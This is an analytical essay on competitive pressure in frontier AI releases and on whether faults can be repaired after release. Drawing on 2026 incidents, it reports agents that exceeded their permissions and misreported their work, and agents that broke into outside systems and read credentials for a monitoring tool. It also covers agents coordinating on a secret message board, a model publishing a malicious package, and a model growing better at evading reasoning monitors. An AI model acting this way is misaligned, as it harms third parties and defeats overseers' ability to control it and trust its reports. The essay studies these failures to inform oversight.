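Deleting every copy of the image would not fully undo the harm to the woman, because her employer has seen it and she may not know who else has. Fontana and colleagues cite a study based on 75 interviews, which found that sexual image abuse caused isolation and damaged relationships as well as immediate distress. In their own Grok cases, roughly a quarter of the people were private individuals, though the AI model that sorted people by public role was right only about half the time.

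Asking for removal can harm victims further, because they have to search for the images and look at them again. Harlan and colleagues cite a 2022 study by the British charity Refuge, in which more than half of those who reported intimate image abuse got no response from the platform and 41% reported the material more than three times.

Counselling can ease a victim's distress, damages can replace lost wages, and a statement from the platform that the image was fake may reassure an employer. A court order can also protect the victim from new images. The British member of parliament Jess Asato asked the High Court in July to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok, according to *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026). Such an order could stop Grok from making more sexualised images of her, but people who had saved the earlier ones would still have them.

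## Whether one release commits rivals to follow

If a court ordered xAI to stop Grok from undressing people in photos, the order would not bind other companies whose tools do the same thing. A release can also push competitors into steps they would otherwise have put off. When one company offers a new feature, users and investors expect it from the others, and once all of them have it, none gains by dropping it alone. Because of this competitive ratchet, a company that withdraws its model does not undo the releases its competitors hurried out in response.

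### Two companies and one risky feature

Suppose companies A and B each earn 6 units of profit from their AI models. Both could add a risky feature, such as letting an agent make payments without approval. If only one company has the feature, it takes 5 units of profit from the other. Offering the feature costs a company 2 units in lawsuits, security and lost trust.

| | B holds back | B releases |
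|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A earns 6, B earns 6 | A earns 1, B earns 9 |
| A releases | A earns 9, B earns 1 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

Suppose companies A and B each earn 6 while both hold back a feature. If A releases it, A earns 9 and B falls to 1, so B does better by releasing it too and earning 4. Each company now earns 4, less than at the start, but either would drop to 1 if it alone withdrew the feature. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

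The result holds only if the feature takes more from a rival (5 here) than it costs the company offering it (2). If it took only 1 from the rival, a company that released it alone would earn 6 + 1 − 2 = 5, which is less than 6, so neither would release it. If damages raised the cost from 2 to 6, releasing alone would again earn 5, and a company that followed its rival would earn 0, compared with 1 if it didn't. The table leaves out harm to everyone else, which could be far larger than the companies' losses.

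It also assumes that the companies choose only once, but they face a similar choice with every new model. If B responds to A's release by releasing in every later round, A gains 3 units in the first round and loses 2 in each round after that, so it is worse off overall after two more rounds. Restraint can therefore last if companies expect to keep competing and can see what the others do. They can easily see a public release, but they may not notice a rival training on their model's answers.

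### Google's response to ChatGPT

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, Google already had a conversational model, LaMDA, which it had announced in May 2021 but had let the public try only in limited demonstrations. In December 2022 Google's managers declared a "code red". The New York Times reported the next month that the company planned to accept more risk in its AI releases and speed up its reviews. Google announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA, on February 6, 2023. An advertisement for Bard got a fact about a space telescope wrong, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on March 21, 111 days after ChatGPT came out.

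ChatGPT seems to have influenced when Google released its chatbot and how cautiously, though it did not cause Google to build one, and Google would probably have released one eventually. The planned change to the reviews is much better evidence of this influence than the dates, because two companies working on the same technology will sometimes launch close together by coincidence.

### From Mythos to Astra

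The rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 is harder to interpret. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners in April and released Fable 5 to the public in June. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities. It expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as perhaps the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of such concerns.

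OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra only 27 days after announcing the slowdown. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, OpenAI concluded that the model did meet the company's critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards before release. Two days later, it gave the model to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT users "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

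OpenAI also said that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. But Fable 5 had come out only two months before the August announcement, and a leading model usually takes longer than that to develop, so OpenAI was almost certainly already working on Astra when Fable 5 came out. Competition more likely affected how long OpenAI was willing to wait before releasing it.

Anthropic's example may also have made OpenAI more careful. Ruberry noted that the phased release of Astra echoed the restricted release of Mythos. Once one company has kept its best hacking model from the public, a second company loses fewer customers by doing the same for a few weeks. The dates fit both explanations, and only internal records could show how much each mattered.

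### Safety policies that allow for a rival's release

Many developers have published policies that set out which abilities they consider dangerous and what they will do if a model has them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review by the AI evaluation group METR, examined twelve of these policies in December 2025. Nine set conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight for halting its development.

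Some developers have reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor behaves worse. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

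Anthropic had a similar provision in its policy in force in December 2025. It could lower its safeguards if a rival's model already posed a serious risk, on the reasoning that Anthropic would then add little to that risk. It would also acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell short, partly because its competitors were not making the same promise.

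These provisions apply the reasoning about marginal risk, so one reckless release could lower everyone's standards. OpenAI's conditions reduce this danger, especially the requirement to announce the change, which lets outsiders challenge it. But OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions are met.

A policy's definition of danger can also depend on what rivals have released. Meta bases its thresholds on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. If a competitor has already released a model that enables the same attack, Meta's model would not uniquely enable it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind use baselines that a rival's release cannot change. OpenAI compares a model's help with biological weapons to the tools people had in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it to a world without generative AI.

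The choice of baseline matters more over time. Suppose each year's best model raises an attacker's chance of success by 2 percentage points. A company that always compares its model with last year's best will find a 2-point increase every year and may never stop releasing models, even though a comparison with a fixed baseline would show a 10-point increase after five years.

In November 2026 Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro despite the model's considerable hacking capabilities, creating something close to the situation described in OpenAI's clause. Thirteen days later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and said it had applied its "strongest safeguards yet". OpenAI does not appear to have used Moonshot's release as a reason to relax them.

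Companies can also loosen safeguards without such a clause, as Anthropic did for medical and biological questions in September, the month Astra came out. Part of that change may only have corrected mistakes, since a safeguard can block fewer harmless questions without becoming weaker.

### The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did not keep well enough to the scope of its tasks and its permissions, and did not report accurately enough on its work (Geo News (2026), *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns*). Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed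 apps*, summarised a Wall Street Journal report that the model had used outside services and taken actions beyond its assignment without asking for permission.

Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task becomes difficult. For example, an agent that can't open a file might stop and ask for help, or look for a password to open it. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than its predecessor, but OpenAI judged that this did not make up for the two faults.

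OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its developer conference, even though no competitor had agreed to wait, which is good evidence against a strict ratchet. But OpenAI gave up less than a cancellation suggests, because GPT-6 Astra, released earlier that month, stayed on sale. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Since GPT-6.1 Astra had been due in October, customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer for an upgrade.

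The faults would also have hurt OpenAI's own customers, since businesses do not want an agent that exceeds its permissions and misreports what it did. OpenAI also had reason to avoid another embarrassment. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the company's agents had already broken into an Australian health statistics site and leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. In the table's terms, OpenAI would probably have lost more by releasing the model than it gained in profit taken from rivals. A company has much less commercial reason to withhold a model that pleases its customers and harms other people, as Grok's image editing did. The August slowdown is more encouraging because most victims of an AI-assisted hack would not be OpenAI's customers, but it lasted less than a month.

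It is also unclear how far GPT-6.2 Astra corrected the faults. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews OpenAI's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. However, it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which is close to one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors of its written reasoning. Because these comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, they do not show whether GPT-6.2 Astra was safer than GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve and the problem itself gets harder.

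OpenAI was still competing. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), it charged 20% less for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra, and it advertised a score 5.5 points above Claude Fable 5.2's on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost.

### ByteDance's ban on distillation

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, may have given up more, because its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly forbade its researchers in 2023 to distill rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023*, points out that the ban came years before the US government threatened Chinese distillers with sanctions, so fear of those sanctions cannot explain the original decision. As of early August 2026, Anthropic had not accused ByteDance of distilling Claude,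 and the US agencies' September advisory did not name ByteDance.

Several smaller Chinese developers that Anthropic did accuse have since overtaken ByteDance's models. This fits the table, where a company that holds back alone earns the least, but it does not prove that the ban caused the lag, because the companies differ in many other ways. Falling behind also harms ByteDance less than it would a start-up whose only product is a model.

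The ban shows that a company can refuse a common practice for years. But it had no visible effect on the other developers, who for most of that time could not have confirmed that ByteDance was following it. Competitors have little reason to copy this kind of private restraint.

### What could reverse a norm

A rule that binds every company removes the fear of holding back alone. The US government's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 stopped only Anthropic, and customers could turn to OpenAI or Moonshot. If a government banned the risky feature in the table for both companies, each would go from 4 units back to 6, so both should welcome the ban. But companies outside the government's reach could still offer the feature, which is a serious problem when some of the best open-weight models come from China.

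Liability can deter release without a ban if it makes the feature expensive enough. In the table, the cost to the company would have to rise from 2 units to more than 5. Smaller damages may reduce profits without changing either company's decision. At a cost of 4, both companies would still release the feature and would earn only 2 each.

Joint commitments have already spread the cautious practice of publishing safety policies. Companies began publishing them in September 2023, and sixteen agreed to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Four more joined later, and twelve had published policies by December 2025. But publishing a policy is easy, and all twelve companies allow themselves to update theirs. A promise to delay a profitable model would be much harder to keep. In September 2026 Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined other industry leaders in calling for slower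 AI development. Such a call can make an agreement easier to reach, but neither company can tell from it how long the other will wait.

Customers can help when a fault affects them directly. A hospital can refuse to buy an agent that hides its mistakes, and if enough hospitals refuse, the unreliable agent no longer takes business from a careful rival. Customers have much less reason to object when someone else bears the harm, and some will prefer the model with fewer safeguards.

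Companies have occasionally stopped a practice at nearly the same time. In June 2020, during protests over police violence in the United States, IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition. Within days, Amazon paused police use of its system for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police until a national law governed it. Amazon later extended its pause indefinitely. The companies needed no formal agreement because the protests had made these sales embarrassing for all of them at once.

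They also had little to lose, since police departments brought in only a tiny part of their revenue. Clearview AI, a small company that specialised in facial recognition, kept selling to the police. For OpenAI and Anthropic, capable models are the main business, so giving up an important ability would cost them far more than turning away the police cost Amazon.

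## When repair after release stops being enough

Few developers can give up an important ability on their own, so most will probably keep releasing models and repairing them afterwards. Repair works if someone notices the fault in time, the fix reaches the source of the harm, and the loss before the fix is bearable. A developer can estimate before a release whether these conditions will hold, so people who disagree about releasing models in general may still agree about a particular one.

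### Three conditions for repair

In the formula for total harm, F is the number of days until the fix. It has two parts:

F = D + R

D is the number of days until someone notices the fault, and R is the number of days from then until the fix. Companies usually advertise a short R. But if a fault goes unnoticed for 54 days and then takes two days to fix, halving the repair time reduces F only from 56 days to 55.

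A developer can estimate D by planting a harmless fault and timing how long its staff take to find it. It can check whether a fix reaches the source by rehearsing a withdrawal and counting the copies, saved answers and connected systems that would keep causing harm. Judging whether the loss is bearable is harder, because it requires estimating the worst that could happen within F days, and the company that profits from a release may tolerate more risk than the people who would suffer the loss.

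Each condition becomes harder to meet as models become more capable. A capable agent may get access to the tools people use to monitor it, which might let it interfere with the monitoring. While OpenAI's agents were breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026, they also broke into OpenAI's own systems. They read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials for a security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

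A fix can also miss what an agent leaves behind. In a separate test on July 19, another OpenAI model found credential-signing material that earlier agents had left in the system, and used it to create a new administrator credential. Shutting down the earlier agents would not have removed that material. OpenAI also found that it had sometimes rewarded agents in training for getting around broken tools in unintended ways. Closing the holes in a test environment does not remove that behavior from the model. Suspending Fable 5 was much simpler because Anthropic could cut off every user's access from its own servers.

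Finally, a capable agent can do damage before anyone reacts. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a security test in which Claude Mythos 5 was attacking a fictional company and wrongly concluded that everything it could reach was part of a simulation. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site where programmers get Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. PyPI's automatic checks removed the package, but Anthropic found out about the incident only when it searched its records in late July.

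### Two faults with the same repair time

Suppose a shop's AI assistant sends ten parcels a day to customers' old addresses, and each mistake costs $50. Suppose also that an AI agent running the pumps at a waterworks responds to an unusual combination of sensor readings by opening the wrong valves, which floods the plant within an hour and causes $10 million of damage. Nobody knew about either fault beforehand, and both companies need ten days from the first harm to a working fix.

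| Time from first harm to fix | Loss at the shop | Loss at the waterworks |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10 days | $5,000 | $10 million |
| 5 days | $2,500 | $10 million |
| 1 day | $500 | $10 million |
| 30 minutes | About $10 | $5 million, if the damage builds up steadily |

Cutting the repair time from ten days to one saves the shop $4,500 but doesn't reduce the damage from the first flood at the waterworks. The waterworks still needs the fix to prevent a second flood. To limit the first, it needs something that acts within minutes without waiting for an engineer, such as an automatic cut-off or a mechanical limit on how many valves can open at once. Otherwise, it has to find the fault before it lets the agent run the pumps.

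Faster repair helps a great deal when inspection reveals a fault, but hardly at all when the fault is discovered only through the disaster it causes. If an engineer at the waterworks found the fault while checking the software, and the dangerous readings had a 1% chance of occurring each day, a ten-day repair would leave a 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6% chance of a flood, or an expected loss of about $960,000. A one-day repair would reduce the expected loss to $100,000.

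Faults like the one at the waterworks will probably become more common as companies give agents more authority. People usually have time to catch a model's mistake in a draft email, but they don't when an agent controls the pumps.

### How long faults have gone unnoticed

Three incidents from 2026 give some idea of D. All of them happened during the companies' own training and testing, not in released products.

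| Incident | Started | Developer found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Claude models break into three organisations' systems | April (the earliest) | July 24 | 12 to 16 weeks |
| An OpenAI agent breaks into an Australian health statistics portal | June 18 | August 11 | 54 days |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | July 9 | July 20 | 11 days |

Anthropic had records of its three incidents all along but did not start searching them until July 23, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. By the next day it had found all three among 141,006 test runs. The two affected organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything either. Anthropic's quick search is somewhat encouraging, because a company that missed incidents only because it had not looked can improve quickly by looking. But a developer that publishes weights has no such records of what people do with them.

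Hugging Face detected the intruding agents well before OpenAI did. The agents took about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, most of them in a single day, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). They stopped on July 13, after Hugging Face's security team cut off network access. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), when Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, OpenAI asked whether it might be affected. Four days later, OpenAI asked for help cancelling some Hugging Face credentials it had found in a separate investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that its own agents were the attackers.

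OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings. CyberScoop reported that the behaviour behind the break-in had appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before. In late May a team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about the message board, but the staff on duty decided the test did not need to stop. The agents entered Hugging Face 12 days later. The monitoring worked, but staff misjudged what it had found, so a short D also requires staff who understand an alert and have the authority to act on it.

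These delays probably understate the problem, because they include only incidents that someone eventually found. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, in some ways faster than the institute had expected.

OpenAI apologised for the intrusion into Australian government websites in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company has blocked live internet access in the research environments involved, and that it says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and called staff to review it. That is plausible, but monitoring is easier to design for a known intrusion than for one that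 hasn't happened yet.

### Whether capability thresholds consider reversibility

Many developers set capability thresholds, which are abilities that trigger stricter safeguards. As of December 2025, nine of the twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* had them. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology applies to a model that could help someone with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic's policy at the time had a very similar threshold, but the companies' next thresholds differed more. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold applies to a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could make a biological threat without human help. Anthropic's next threshold covered a model that could substantially help the weapons programme of a state with moderate resources.

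OpenAI requires a model at its High level to have adequate safeguards before release. A model at its Critical level must have them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The second rule makes sense given the incidents of 2026, because an unreleased model carried out most of the break-in at Hugging Face.

The thresholds depend on what a model can do, not on whether its developer could withdraw it. Eleven of the twelve policies include security for model weights, which helps prevent an irreversible release by theft but does not stop a developer from publishing them. Reversibility can still matter indirectly. If a policy requires safeguards that work, and anyone who downloads the model can remove them, the developer should conclude that it cannot publish the weights, but it makes that judgement itself. The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI addresses release more explicitly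 by setting stricter triggers for open-weight models than for closed ones.

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) also relies mainly on capabilities. The code is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to meet their obligations under the AI Act. Developers who sign it must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached, so that they decide what would be too dangerous before they build it. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, when they look for further risks they must also consider whether a harm could happen too fast for safeguards to keep up and whether the damage would be "difficult or impossible to reverse".

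The code comes closer than most company policies to treating reversible and irreversible releases differently. It requires safeguards to withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how the developer distributes the model, and it suggests holding back the weights at first as one possible measure. However, it sets no lower capability threshold for models with published weights. A developer could add one by judging these models by what a skilled attacker might get them to do after several years of better methods, and hosted models by what users can get them to do before the company could react.

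### Reporting deadlines and the speed of harm

Developers of advanced models must report a critical safety incident within 15 days under California's SB 53 and within 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, according to The Paypers' "New York RAISE Act" (November 2026). California shortens its deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. For high-risk AI systems, the EU's AI Act generally allows up to 15 days, but only 10 days after a death and two days after a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, according to the law firm Freshfields. The same two-day limit applies to the most advanced general-purpose models, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

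All of these periods are much longer than the hour for which Claude's malicious package was available, or the day in which OpenAI's agents did most of their work at Hugging Face. They also start when the developer learns of the incident, not when it happens. A report will therefore rarely stop the harm it describes, but it can still help others, such as a second company whose systems have the same flaw.

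OpenAI learned of the Australian intrusion on August 11 but did not tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until September 10, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). The agency would have known 27 days earlier with a 72-hour notification deadline and 15 days earlier with a 15-day one, but neither would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the intrusion. The American laws might not have applied even if the intrusion had happened in the United States, because SB 53 mostly covers incidents involving death, injury or a risk of catastrophe. Reports under SB 53 also go to a state agency, not to the victim.

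OpenAI said it waited because it wanted to give Australia a full account, and later acknowledged that it should have shared preliminary findings. The EU's rules address this problem by letting a company submit an incomplete first report. That seems better than a longer deadline, because a victim can change its passwords without knowing exactly why an agent took them.

### Whether a loss of control allows a second attempt

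Some people believe that repair would fail completely if humans lost control of a highly capable AI system. Such a system might hide what it was doing, copy itself to computers its developer did not control, and do irreparable damage before anyone could stop it. All three conditions for repair would then fail at once. Bostrom also argues that an existential catastrophe might leave nobody to apply the lesson.

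People with this worry see the break-in at Hugging Face as a small version of the problem. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that thousands of agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret board. Researchers told Axios that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. One of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get".

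Others expect failures to remain correctable because defences improve and AI systems still have to act through human institutions. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue more broadly that the speed of human and organisational change limits how quickly AI can transform society. Claude met such limits on a small scale when publishing the malicious package. It needed an account, which required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number. Claude could not find a free number, and its several attempts to get money for one failed. It then found an email provider that did not ask for a number, so these checks delayed the attack but did not prevent it.

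There is better evidence that institutions can learn from failures. During one of the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) tests, agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest security tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. By October it could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The UK government reported in December 2025 that the institute's testers took several hours to find a general jailbreak for a newer model, about 40 times as long as the minutes needed for an earlier one. The extra time would discourage a casual user but not a determined attacker, and the testers could still bypass the safeguards of every system they examined.

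Anthropic reported that the newest of the three Claude models involved in its incidents stopped by itself once it recognised a target as real, while the oldest carried on. This gave the company "cautious optimism", but it warned that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

In all of these cases, people were still able to make corrections after the failure, which does not show that they could do so with a much more capable system. The cases are, however, evidence against the idea that developers never learn in time. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether a serious loss of control would follow smaller failures that people notice and fix, or would come from a system that had given little sign of trouble.

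People who expect no second chance to correct a failure should worry less if controlled tests show that newer models reliably stop when they leave their assigned task, even when nothing in the test indicates that anyone is watching. They should also be somewhat reassured if an agent copies itself to outside computers and companies find and shut down every copy within days. People who expect failures to stay correctable should worry more if an agent keeps running after its developer has tried to stop it, or if a type of failure the developer thought it had fixed returns in a more serious form in the next model.

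A year without incidents would persuade neither side, because models could have become either safer or better at avoiding detection. A company could help distinguish these explanations by planting faults and counting how many its monitors catch. If they catch 18 of 20 planted faults and also find nine real ones, about ten real faults probably occurred. If they catch only two of the 20 and still find nine real ones, the real total is probably about 90. But a highly capable model may hide its actions better than staff can hide a planted fault, so a poor result should raise concern more than a good one lowers it.
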